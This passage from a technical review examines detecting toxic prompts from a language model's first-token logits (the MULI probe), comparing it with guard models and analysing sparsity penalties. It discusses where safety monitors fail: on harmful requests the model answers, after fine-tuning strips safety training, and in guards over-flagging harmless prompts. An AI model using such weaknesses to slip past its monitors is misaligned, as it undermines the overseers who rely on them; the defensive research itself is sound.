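| LM-BFF word search | 64 | 84.3% |
| AMuLaP | 64 | 87.0% |
| LM-BFF and AMuLaP combined | 64 | 90.1% |
| AutoPrompt, with its own prompt | Standard training set | 91.4% |

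Some of the differences come from the prompts and test sentences, which varied between rows. Still, using two obvious words gives a score within seven points of the best search. Searching for words helps less reliably on other tasks. AMuLaP beat hand-picked words at recognising duplicate questions, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 61.5 against 49.7, but lost at recognising paraphrases, with 56.7 against 61.9.

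Another approach starts from the class name and spreads the weight over related words. According to *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025), earlier work took these words from external knowledge bases, which improved their quality but scaled poorly to large vocabularies. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Cross-Lingual Generalized Zero-Shot Classification* (2025) uses the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of the class name, and weights each token's logit in proportion to exp(similarity). If the class name has a similarity of 1 to itself and two neighbours have 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, which is close to a plain average. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), which presents a method for detecting implicit hate speech, a language model proposes candidate words and a filter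 keeps those that are close to one class and far from the others.

The meaning of a label word may matter less when the prompt contains examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, compared meaningful labels with swapped and abstract ones. In the two-class task, the model began to rely mainly on how the examples paired texts with labels.

### "Yes", "No" and the words of a refusal

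A prompt can also state the task as a question, so that "Yes" and "No" serve as label words for any task. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, asked a version of GPT-4o whether a passage contained harassment or violence, and used the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the score. They also tested the method on film reviews and on detecting false answers to factual questions. The method was a strong baseline, although probes trained on activations could beat it given enough labelled data, most clearly on false answers. Including as many as 32 examples in the prompt did not help, and more examples tended to worsen the results on harassment and violence. The model must also process the passage again to answer the question, in addition to producing its normal reply.

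Hu and colleagues avoided that extra step by looking at how Llama 2 would begin its ordinary reply. They compared two kinds of score on the first 100 benign and the first 100 toxic prompts from the ToxicChat test set. The first was the refusal rate, which is the share of up to 100 sampled responses per prompt that began with a typical refusal phrase. The second was the logit of a single word ("Sorry", "Cannot" or "I") as the first token of the reply. Half the prompts are toxic, so random guessing gives an AUPRC of about 50%.

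| Score | AUPRC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, 1 response | 71.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal rate, 10 responses | 77.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal rate, 100 responses | 79.3% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 76.5% | 30% | 9% | 5% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 79.3% | 45% | 13% | 10% |
| Logit of "I" | 83.8% | 47% | 31% | 24% |

By AUPRC, one logit does about as well as 100 sampled responses and takes a small fraction of the compute. The true positive rates of zero arise because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%. If the model refuses a benign prompt every time, no toxic prompt can score higher, so any threshold that lets that benign prompt through also lets every toxic prompt through. The zero at a 1% false positive rate implies that the model refused at least two of the 100 benign prompts all 100 times.

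If the model refuses a prompt 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 sampled responses will all be refusals. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance is 90%. Distinguishing such prompts from ones that the model practically always refuses would take hundreds or thousands of responses. A logit involves no sampling and has no fixed maximum, so two prompts rarely have the same logit.

The figures at low false positive rates are rough because there are only 100 benign prompts. The drop from 31% to 24% for "I", for example, depends on a single benign prompt. Even so, "I" is a strong signal. Someone choosing words by meaning would probably leave it out, since it has no obvious connection with harm, but Hu and colleagues observed that a reply starting with "I" was usually a refusal.

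Hu and colleagues also tested "Cannot" on the full test sets. On ToxicChat, it caught 8.3% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate, slightly more than LlamaGuard or OpenAI's Moderation API. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 71%, well below LlamaGuard's 91%. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, it caught only 2% at the 0.1% rate, compared with 64% for the Moderation API. One fixed word is an unreliable filter, and they next learned weights for the whole vocabulary.

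### What fixed words miss

A class may be broader than any one word. PETAL's words for computer questions included "hardware" and "software", neither of which covers the category alone. In Shin and colleagues' sentiment tests, using three label words per class instead of one raised accuracy by about five points for BERT and ten for RoBERTa. Synonyms are a bigger problem for probes on probabilities than for probes on raw logits, because a higher logit for "Unfortunately" lowers the probability of "Sorry" but not necessarily its logit.

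Some words have no single logit because the vocabulary splits them into pieces. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* lists "clean" and "toxic" among the pairs of words that can have different numbers of tokens. A probe on the first token then uses only part of a word, and other words may start with the same part. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores and calibrates the whole label, which requires the model to score the later tokens too.

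Classifying text in several languages requires words from each language. For comments on political questions, Schick and Schütze used "Yes" and "No" for English and added "Oui" and "Non" for French and "Ja" and "Nein" for German. Similarly, a probe on "Sorry" may miss a refusal that the model would write in French.

The prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of label words. With fixed label words and no training, Schick and Schütze's patterns averaged 69.5% accuracy on news topics, and the best reached 79.4%. They identified the best pattern from its test results, which requires labelled data. The format of the answer matters too, even after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a fine-tuned Mistral 7B that wrote out its labels had an F1 score of 0.26 with single letters and 0.84 with a structured list, on a task where a text can have several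 labels. Users of a chat model can also change the format. If they ask for a reply in code, the first token is likely to be a code symbol, whether or not the request is harmful.

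## Learning weights over the whole vocabulary from the first response token

MULI replaces the single fixed word with a weight for every token in the vocabulary, and learns those weights from labelled prompts. Hu and colleagues did most of their analysis with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens includes "Sorry" and "Cannot", along with punctuation marks, line breaks and pieces of words in other languages. Any token can contribute to the classification if its score differs between toxic and benign prompts.

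### How MULI scores a prompt

For each new prompt, the detector takes five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the language model and take the logits of all tokens at the first position of the reply.
2. Turn the logits into probabilities p_i with softmax, and the probabilities into log-odds, ℓ_i = ln p_i − ln(1 − p_i).
3. Standardise each token's log-odds with the mean m_i and standard deviation s_i that the token had on training prompts.
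4. Multiply each standardised value by the token's weight and add everything up with the bias: score = Σ_i w_i (ℓ_i − m_i) / s_i + b.
5. Flag the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a role-play prompt asks for something harmful. The model will very probably begin its reply with "Of course", but it gives "Sorry" a probability of 3%. The log-odds of "Sorry" are then ln(0.03 / 0.97) = −3.5. If they average −9 on the training prompts, with a standard deviation of 2, "Sorry" is 2.8 standard deviations above its usual level. With a weight of 0.2, it adds 0.55 to the score. (These numbers are invented.) The reply would rarely begin with "Sorry", but 3% is high for that token, and standardising shows this.

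Training minimises

Σ BCE(σ(score), y) + λ Σ_i |w_i|

where y is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a benign one, and BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is the usual cost −log p(correct label). The second term is the L1 penalty, with λ = 0.001; leaving it out costs about two points of AUPRC. Hu and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent for 500 passes through the training set, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 128 prompts, which comes to about 20,000 updates. The language model stays fixed, so it only has to process each training prompt once.

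The model already computes the logits to generate its response, so the probe adds little more than a softmax and 32,000 multiplications. A separate detector can double the compute needed to handle a prompt.

### Results on prompts from real users

ToxicChat's training set has 4,698 benign and 384 toxic prompts, 113 of which are jailbreaks. The test set has 362 toxic prompts, 91 of which are jailbreaks. MULI's AUPRC on the test set was 91.3%, compared with 70.1% for LlamaGuard and 63.1% for OpenAI's Moderation API. The table converts the published catch rates into numbers of prompts.

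| False positive rate | Benign prompts flagged (of 4,721) | Toxic prompts caught by MULI (of 362) | LlamaGuard | Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 472 | 356 | 329 | 312 |
| 1% | about 47 | 294 | 180 | 141 |
| 0.1% | about 5 | 154 | 19 | 22 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 87 | 5 | 10 |

At the 0.1% rate, MULI catches 42.5% of the toxic prompts, about eight times as many as LlamaGuard. However, only about five benign prompts determine the threshold, and MULI's detections fall from 154 to 87 when no false positives are allowed. In another table, Hu and colleagues report 159 and 99 detections for what appears to be the same detector, so differences of a dozen prompts mean little in the bottom two rows. The comparison at 1% is more reliable because it uses ten times as many benign prompts to set the threshold.

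They also asked GPT-4o to label each prompt "Toxic" or "Not Toxic". It caught 71.8% of the toxic prompts with a false positive rate of 1.4%. MULI catches 86.7% at the same rate. GPT-4o mini caught 51.7% at a false positive rate of 1.0%, compared with 81.2% for MULI. The instruction to GPT-4o did not define toxicity, whereas MULI had 5,082 labelled examples of what ToxicChat's annotators considered toxic or not.

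A second test used hand-labelled prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each group of similar prompts went entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set, which kept near-copies of test prompts out of training. The test set has 5,221 benign and 1,798 toxic prompts. Here the Moderation API was close behind MULI, with an AUPRC of 97.6% against 98.2%. With about five false alarms, MULI caught 1,202 toxic prompts, the API 1,146 and LlamaGuard 131. With no false alarms, the API caught 1,024 and MULI 964.

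Hu and colleagues attribute the API's better results on the LMSYS data to an easier dataset. The API gave a score above 0.5 to 71.5% of the toxic prompts in the LMSYS data, but to only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. The LMSYS prompts are probably easier in general, not just for the API, because LlamaGuard and MULI also detect a larger share of the toxic ones at a false positive rate of 1%.

Most of MULI's worst mistakes are borderline cases. After the request for "naughty lines", the highest-scoring benign ToxicChat prompts are requests for a tweet by an OnlyFans model and for "something risque". The toxic prompt with the third-lowest score is a request for "Walter whites recipe", a reference to the drug maker in *Breaking Bad*. Another low-scoring toxic prompt contains one degrading sentence in a long request to compare two biographies.

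A more worrying false alarm is the highest-scoring benign prompt in the LMSYS data, which asks for a romantic lesbian story about a girl who is paralysed. A single prompt can't establish a bias, but Hu and colleagues did not check whether MULI works equally well across demographic groups. Anyone who deploys such a filter should check this.

### Raw logits in place of log-odds

The log-odds turn out to matter little. Hu and colleagues trained the same probe on four versions of the first-token scores, with these results on ToxicChat:

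| Features | AUPRC | Caught at 1% FPR (of 362) | Caught at 0.1% FPR | Caught at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 91.3% | 294 | 154 | 87 |
| Log-probabilities | 91.3% | 294 | 154 | 87 |
| Raw logits | 91.0% | 292 | 163 | 108 |
| Probabilities | 36.5% | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Log-odds and log-probabilities differ noticeably only for the few most likely tokens, which explains the identical counts. The raw-logit version, which is linear in the final hidden activation, does just as well, so MULI's success does not depend on the nonlinearity of the softmax normaliser.

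Probabilities fail because most of the useful changes are tiny in absolute terms. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0001% to 0.01% on toxic prompts. Its log-odds rise by 4.6, which is a clear signal, but its probability rises by less than 0.0001, which is negligible compared with the 50% probability the same token has on an occasional prompt.

### Unfamiliar data and small training sets

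The comparisons above favour MULI, because it learned from the training half of each dataset and the other detectors did not. Hu and colleagues also tested each probe on the dataset it was not trained on, and both probes on a third dataset, which OpenAI had published to evaluate its Moderation API. Each cell gives the AUPRC, then the share of toxic prompts caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

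| Detector | ToxicChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI trained on ToxicChat | 91.3%, 42.5% | 95.9%, 31.3% | 85.8%, 24.9% |
| MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M | 79.6%, 33.4% | 98.2%, 66.9% | 87.5%, 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard | 70.1%, 5.3% | 92.7%, 7.3% | 84.7%, 14.6% |
| Moderation API | 63.1%, 6.1% | 97.6%, 63.7% | 87.0%, 15.1% |

Switching datasets halves the probe's catch rate on the LMSYS prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, to less than half the API's, so the paper's description of the loss as slight fits only some of the figures. On ToxicChat, the probe trained on other data still performs much better than both established detectors. On OpenAI's own dataset, all four detectors have nearly the same AUPRC, and at a false positive rate of 10% the API catches 82% of toxic prompts while the two probes catch 78% to 79%. MULI does better there only at strict thresholds.

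Surprisingly few labels are enough for a usable probe:

| Training prompts | AUPRC on ToxicChat | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 60.8% | 13.8% |
| 50 | 80.8% | 63.8% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 86.1% | 69.1% | 27.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.3% | 79.8% | 41.4% |
| 5,082 | 91.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% |

The smallest training set had nine benign prompts and one toxic prompt, and the resulting probe still beat LlamaGuard's AUPRC of 70.1%. The probe has 32,000 weights, but if they all start at zero, the first updates raise the weight of every token that scored higher on the toxic prompt than on the benign ones. Each of these tokens may be a poor indicator of toxicity by itself, but the weighted sum will separate toxic prompts from benign ones as long as other toxic prompts raise many of the same scores. A different toxic example might have worked much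 better or worse, though, and the paper's table gives only one result for each training set size, with no spread over repeated draws.

Ten labelled prompts are also too few to set the threshold. It takes thousands of benign prompts to find the score that only one in a thousand exceeds. The published catch rates use thresholds chosen on the test set. A service would have to set its threshold in advance on other traffic, so its actual false positive rate could differ from the target.

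### Differences between base models

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 language models. A selection, again on ToxicChat:

| Base model | AUPRC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 91.7% | 81.2% | 46.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 91.4% | 82.3% | 43.9% |
| Koala 7B | 90.0% | 81.2% | 37.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88.5% | 77.4% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 70.4% | 27.6% |
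| Llama 3 8B | 86.2% | 72.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, quantised | 81.6% | 63.8% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, quantised | 78.4% | 62.7% | 18.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 78.0% | 57.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-2 | 63.5% | 40.9% | 9.4% |
| Flan-T5 small | 49.7% | 27.9% | 3.0% |

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, cuts the 7B model's catch rate at 0.1% from 43.9% to 18.2%, and at 0.01% from 27.4% to 0.6%. The paper doesn't explain why. Rounding errors may add noise to every logit, and this noise may affect a probe that relies on small shifts in many logits more than it affects the model's choice of the most likely token. An operator who serves a quantised model can't assume that the results for the unquantised model apply.

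### The refusal explanation

Hu and colleagues attribute MULI's accuracy to safety training, which leaves a leaning towards refusal in the first-token scores even when the model complies.

A check on 200 ToxicChat prompts supports the link between refusals and first-token scores. The prompts were split at the median by how often the model refused in 100 sampled replies, and separately at the median score for "Sorry". The two splits agreed on 86% of the prompts. Each measure distinguishes toxic from benign prompts with at most about 81% accuracy, so the splits would agree on at most about 69% of prompts if the toxicity label were all that connected them. The score for "Sorry" therefore carries information about refusals beyond what the toxicity label explains, although the paper describes the correlation between the two measures as weak.

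*SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for simulating conversations, reports an extreme case in which nearly all the probability falls on one first token when the model refuses. On harmful requests, the token "I", as in "I'm sorry", had an average probability of 95% at the start of the reply, while on harmless requests the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 26%.

As further evidence, Hu and colleagues plotted MULI's performance on each base model against that model's resistance to human-written jailbreaks, measured on HarmBench. MULI performed better on more resistant models. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the models also differ in size, age and training data.

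GPT-2 is the hardest case to explain by refusal, because it dates from 2019, has no safety training, and never learned to refuse. It merely continues whatever text it receives. A probe on its first-token scores still reaches an AUPRC of 63.5% on ToxicChat, level with the Moderation API and far above the 7% expected from guessing. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the probe catches 34 toxic prompts, compared with 22 for the API. The probe probably works because the next word depends on the subject and tone of a text. A request for pornography and a question about spreadsheets lead to different continuations, and trained weights can use that difference without any refusal.

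Probes on first-token scores can also classify film reviews, which give the model nothing to refuse, so the scores evidently carry a good deal of general information about the input. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* trained MULI-style probes on the first-token scores of Llama 3.2 3B and measured 93.2% accuracy on SST-2 and 86.5% on the longer IMDB reviews.

The 28-point difference in AUPRC between GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B is not a fair estimate of how much refusal adds, because Llama 2 is also a far larger model. Within the Flan-T5 family of instruction-following models, going from the small to the XL version raises the AUPRC by the same 28 points. Comparing Llama 2 before and after its safety training would be a much better test, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

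The answer matters for harmful prompts that the model would answer, since those most need a filter. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guard models and activation probes catch fewer of the harmful requests a model answers than of those it refuses, and that the model's internal signs of harm and refusal are weaker on the requests it answers. Karne did not test a probe on output scores, but one that relied mainly on refusal words would probably share the weakness. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses the probability of a refusal at the first token as a baseline, and concludes that faithful monitors that read hidden activations do no better than the model's own behaviour.

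A user with access to the weights can also remove safety training by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues expect MULI to work poorly on a model altered in this way, and suggest running it on a separate, intact model, which requires the extra computation that MULI was meant to avoid. They did not test MULI on prompts written to make the probe misclassify them.

### Newer detectors

LlamaGuard dates from 2023, and the Moderation API and GPT-4o were the versions available in 2024. Later releases of LlamaGuard also fall well short of MULI on ToxicChat, where MULI catches 81% of toxic prompts with a false positive rate of 1%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured three generations of LlamaGuard at their default settings. The first caught 47% of toxic prompts with a false positive rate of 1.4%, the second caught 37% at 3.1%, and the third caught 50%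 at 5.0%.

Most later comparisons report only an F1 score, which Hu and colleagues do not give, but it follows from their counts. At a false positive rate of 1%, MULI catches 294 toxic prompts, misses 68 and flags about 47 benign ones:

F1 = 2 × 294 / (2 × 294 + 68 + 47) = 84%

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested several guard models from 2024 as the other detectors, and *Exstill* (2026) tested six current ones.

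| Detector | F1 on ToxicChat | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MULI on Llama 2 7B | 84% | Calculated from Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 83.1% | *Exstill* |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | 82.2% | *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* |
| MULI, later comparison | 77.8% | *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 75.6% | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 73.3% | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |
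| WildGuard | 70.1% | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54.1% | Chrabąszcz and colleagues |

The top row somewhat favors MULI, because its threshold was chosen on the test set and its weights were learned from ToxicChat's training set. ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier with 780 million parameters, is a closer comparison because it was also trained on ToxicChat. Its AUPRC is 88.5%, slightly below MULI's 91.3%. General-purpose guards have to apply one definition of harm to every dataset, so some of their apparent errors on ToxicChat will reflect differences between that definition and the annotators'.

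The lower figure for MULI is hard to trace. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* credits it to the 2023 paper that introduced ToxicChat, but that paper predates MULI. The row lists 0.13 million weights, which fits Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and not Llama 2's 32,000, so the probe probably ran on a Llama 3 model. Hu and colleagues' own detector lost about five points of AUPRC when they moved it from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B.

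The same paper has a cleaner comparison on WildGuardMix, a large collection of direct requests and jailbreaks. MULI on Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 of 83.8%, while WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same collection, reached 88.9%. A Llama-based Aegis guard scored 82.1% and Llama Guard 2 scored 70.4%. The paper's best probes on hidden activations came close to WildGuard. With equal access to training data, a dedicated guard can thus still be more accurate, but it requires running a second model.

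Very small dedicated classifiers use less compute, but they can be too specialised to replace a toxicity filter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists F1 scores of 32.1% and 34.2% on ToxicChat for the two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta designed to detect attacks such as jailbreaks rather than toxic content in general.

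A high F1 on ToxicChat is also weak evidence of how well a classifier handles harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Exstill* tested guards on the thousand hardest prompts of this kind in the OR-Bench benchmark, and the two Qwen3Guard models flagged 73% and 82% of them. Some of the benign prompts that MULI scored highest also contain sensitive words, but Hu and colleagues did not test MULI on a set built to provoke such mistakes.

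## What a sparsity penalty keeps, and whether the word list can be read

An L1 penalty on the token weights should leave a probe that a person can read, because it sets many of the weights to zero. A single weight is enough to see why. Suppose the best weight for a token without any penalty is x, and moving away from x costs ½(x − w)². With an L1 penalty, training has to

minimise ½(x − w)² + λ|w|

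Bach, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties*, derive the solution, known as soft thresholding:

w = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ, 0)

Every weight moves towards zero by the same amount λ, and a weight that started within λ of zero stops there. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)w² gives a different formula:

w = x / (1 + λ)

The L2 penalty divides every weight by the same number, so only a weight that was already zero ends up at zero. Its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, whereas the L1 penalty's pull stays constant until the weight reaches zero. Elastic net uses both penalties, applying the L1 subtraction first and then the L2 division. The table shows the result of each method on three invented weights, with λ = 0.2 for both penalties.

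| Method | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| L1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Keep the largest weight only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The table treats each token separately, which is correct only if the tokens' scores are uncorrelated. In a real probe the tokens compete. The optimality conditions that Bach and colleagues give imply that, in L1-penalised logistic regression, token i can have a weight of zero only if

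|Σ_n (σ(s_n) − y_n) x_ni| ≤ λ

Here x_ni is the standardised score of token i on training prompt n, and σ(s_n) − y_n is the probe's current error on that prompt. Whether a token gets a nonzero weight therefore depends on how well its scores track the errors that remain after the other tokens are used. Even a token that predicts the label very well can get zero weight if another token already provides the same information.

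### Choosing the top k tokens

Searching for the best k tokens is rarely practical, because Llama 2's 32,000 tokens form 512 million pairs and 5.5 trillion triples. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they looked for individual neurons that respond to features such as French text or Python code. Their shortcuts included ranking neurons by the difference between their class means, by their mutual information with the label, or by the size of their weights in an L1 probe. After any of these rankings, they refitted a logistic regression on the top k neurons. Refitting undoes the shrinkage that an L1 penalty applies even to the weights it keeps, such as the drop from 0.90 to 0.70 in the table.

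Ranking features by raw mean difference can mislead when their scales differ, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) note in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Suppose the logit of "The" averages 13 on toxic prompts and 12 on benign ones, with a standard deviation of 4, while the logit of "Sorry" averages 3.8 and 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Ranking by raw difference puts "The" first, although its means differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation and those of "Sorry" differ by two. MULI avoids this by standardising its features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides each feature by its average non-zero size before ranking.

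Ranking tokens one at a time also tends to fill the list with near-duplicates, which an L1 penalty would mostly skip. The difference may not affect accuracy much in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both mean differences and L1 selection on a probe for harmful prompts and got generally similar results. An L1 penalty is also not guaranteed to find the best short list. *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) proves that, in the worst case, some solution with fewer non-zero coefficients can do better.

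### The price of a direction

For a probe on raw logits, many sets of token weights produce the same direction u = Σ w_i r_i, where r_i is token i's row of the unembedding matrix, and an L1 penalty favours the cheapest. The penalty on a direction is therefore proportional to

cost(u) = min Σ_i |w_i|, subject to Σ_i w_i r_i = u

The vectors with a penalty of at most 1 form a solid whose corners are token rows and their negatives. A vector equal to one token's row has a penalty of at most 1, however long the row is, so the penalty favours tokens with long rows. Standardising the features removes most of this advantage. A direction far from every row needs a combination of tokens with a larger total weight. With or without standardising, using the penalty means assuming that the concept lies close to the rows of a few words.

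This minimisation is a linear programme, which always has a solution with at most d non-zero weights, or 4,096 of the 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B. This guarantee is weak because a list that long hardly restricts the probe. A list short enough to read requires a larger λ, which rules out some directions the probe would otherwise have used.

Another option is to train a dense probe first and look for words afterwards. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) approximates a direction as a sparse sum of token vectors. A simpler method lists the tokens whose rows align best with the direction, but the result can be gibberish. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried this on its probes at many layers and found no meaningful words. At layer 15 of one model, the top tokens included "PRES", "pesc" and "prescribe".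 Alignment also differs from weight, since a token can align closely with u and have a weight of zero.

### Almost zero

Hu and colleagues trained MULI with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which does not produce exact zeros even with an L1 penalty. Langford, Li and Zhang (2008) explain in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* that each update adds one floating-point number to another, and two such numbers seldom sum to exactly zero.

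With MULI's learning rate of 0.0005 and λ of 0.001, the penalty moves a weight by 0.0000005 per update. A useless weight of 0.0000003 therefore overshoots zero to −0.0000002, returns to 0.0000003 on the next update, and keeps alternating indefinitely. Over the roughly 20,000 updates of MULI's training, the penalty can move a weight by at most 0.01. That may still be a lot for a probe that adds up 32,000 standardised scores, but it is a weak L1 penalty.

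The remedy is to apply soft thresholding after each gradient step, with a threshold equal to the learning rate times λ. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) presents this proximal update alongside the plain one. Langford and colleagues developed a version for data that arrive one example at a time. Rounding small weights to zero after training is easier, but the probe's accuracy must then be tested again, because the removed weights can have a large combined effect. If 20,000 weights of 0.0001 belong to tokens whose scores rise together by one standard deviation, removing them changes the probe's score by 2.

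Hu and colleagues say the weights in the middle 70% of their ranking are usually "very close to zero". The other 30% is about 9,600 tokens, which is too many for anyone to check word by word and more than twice as many as an exact L1 solution on raw logits would need.

### What the penalty does for MULI

Hu and colleagues trained MULI on ToxicChat with an L1 penalty, with an L2 penalty and with no penalty. The catch rates below are converted to the number of toxic prompts caught, out of 362.

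| Penalty | AUPRC | Caught at 10% FPR | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91.29% | 356 | 294 | 154 (42.54%) | 87 |
| L2 | 90.66% | 352 | 292 | 156 (43.09%) | 92 |
| None | 89.05% | 337 | 282 | 163 (45.03%) | 106 |

L1 gives the best AUPRC and no penalty gives the worst. The order reverses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the largest gap there is nine prompts and about five benign prompts set the threshold, so the ablation can't show which penalty is best at strict thresholds. The differences at 10% and 1% are based on many more benign prompts.

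The L2 penalty sets no weights to zero, but it gains 1.6 of the 2.2 points of AUPRC that L1 gains over no penalty, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the weights small. Even the unpenalised probe does well, although it has more than six weights per training prompt. Its weights probably stay small too, because training takes small steps and stops after a fixed number of passes. None of the three probes has a short word list, so the ablation provides little evidence about how accurate a probe with 20 or 50 words would be.

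### Where the refusal words rank

To see what MULI had learned, Hu and colleagues picked five words that typically begin a refusal and five that typically begin a compliant reply, and looked up their weights. They define a token's rank as the share of all weights that are larger than its own. Since the label 1 stands for toxic, a rank near 0% means strong evidence of toxicity, and a rank near 100% means strong evidence that a prompt is benign. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two ends of the scale, but it conflicts with the definition and with the low ranks of most refusal words.)

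| Word | 10 ToxicChat prompts | 100 | 1,000 | All 5,082 | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 27.6% | 20.8% | 55.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| "Sorry" | 6.8% | 6.7% | 52.7% | 80.4% | 2.4% |
| "Cannot" | 23.5% | 12.2% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| "I" | 0.3% | 1.1% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| "Unable" | 38.7% | 34.4% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| "OK" | 85.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% | 93.8% | 58.4% |
| "Sure" | 93.4% | 74.8% | 70.1% | 26.0% | 90.7% |
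| "Here" | 72.3% | 60.7% | 69.3% | 46.8% | 73.4% |
| "Yes" | 86.4% | 72.9% | 78.2% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
| "Good" | 85.0% | 89.4% | 37.7% | 92.5% | 94.0% |

The LMSYS probe fits the refusal explanation well. All five refusal words rank in the top fifth, and all five compliant words rank in the bottom half. The probe trained on all of ToxicChat is harder to explain. "Cannot" and "Unable" are near the top, but "Sorry" ranks at 80.4%, well below "Sure" and "Yes". Weights around that rank are usually close to zero, so "Sorry" probably has little effect on this probe's output, rather than counting as evidence that a prompt is harmless. Yet the logit of "Sorry" alone detects toxic ToxicChat prompts fairly well.

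"Cannot" has a relatively large weight in both fully trained probes, but about 180 tokens have larger weights in the ToxicChat probe, and about 3,100 do in the LMSYS probe. Someone who read the tokens with the hundred largest weights in each probe would find only one of the five refusal words, "Unable", in the ToxicChat list and none in the LMSYS list.

The ranks also change as the training set grows. With ten prompts, "Sorry" ranks at 6.8% and "Unable" at 38.7%; with 5,082, their order is reversed and the gap is much wider. After the first updates, training responds mainly to the remaining errors, so weight can shift between tokens with similar scores. A larger training set means more updates per pass, which allows more of these shifts.

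### Tokens that stand in for each other

A vocabulary contains many groups of tokens whose scores rise and fall together, such as "Sorry" with and without a leading space or a capital letter, synonyms like "Unfortunately", and translations. Small differences between training samples can determine which token in a group receives the weight.

Suppose the scores of "Sorry" and "sorry" have a correlation of 0.98, and in sample A their correlations with the label are 0.50 and 0.49. The probe minimises half the mean squared error on standardised data, plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. "Sorry" then gets a weight of 0.40. The correlation left over for "sorry" is 0.49 − 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.098, which is just below 0.1, so its weight is zero. In sample B, the two correlations with the label are swapped, so "sorry" gets the weight of 0.40 and "Sorry" gets zero.

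| Penalty | Sample A: "Sorry", "sorry" | Sample B: "Sorry", "sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.40, 0 | 0, 0.40 |
| L2 | 0.28, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.28 |
| Elastic net | 0.23, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.23 |

The two L1 probes classify nearly every prompt alike, but their word lists do not overlap. L2 and elastic net split the weight between the two tokens, so their lists change less. Elastic net can still set the weights of unrelated tokens to zero, so it is a reasonable choice when someone intends to read the list, although the list will be longer than L1's.

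A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the probe doesn't use the related concept. In MULI, for example, "Unable" may provide the signal that "Sorry" would otherwise have provided. The sign of a weight is also unreliable, since a probe can put a positive weight on "bad" and still recognise good reviews.

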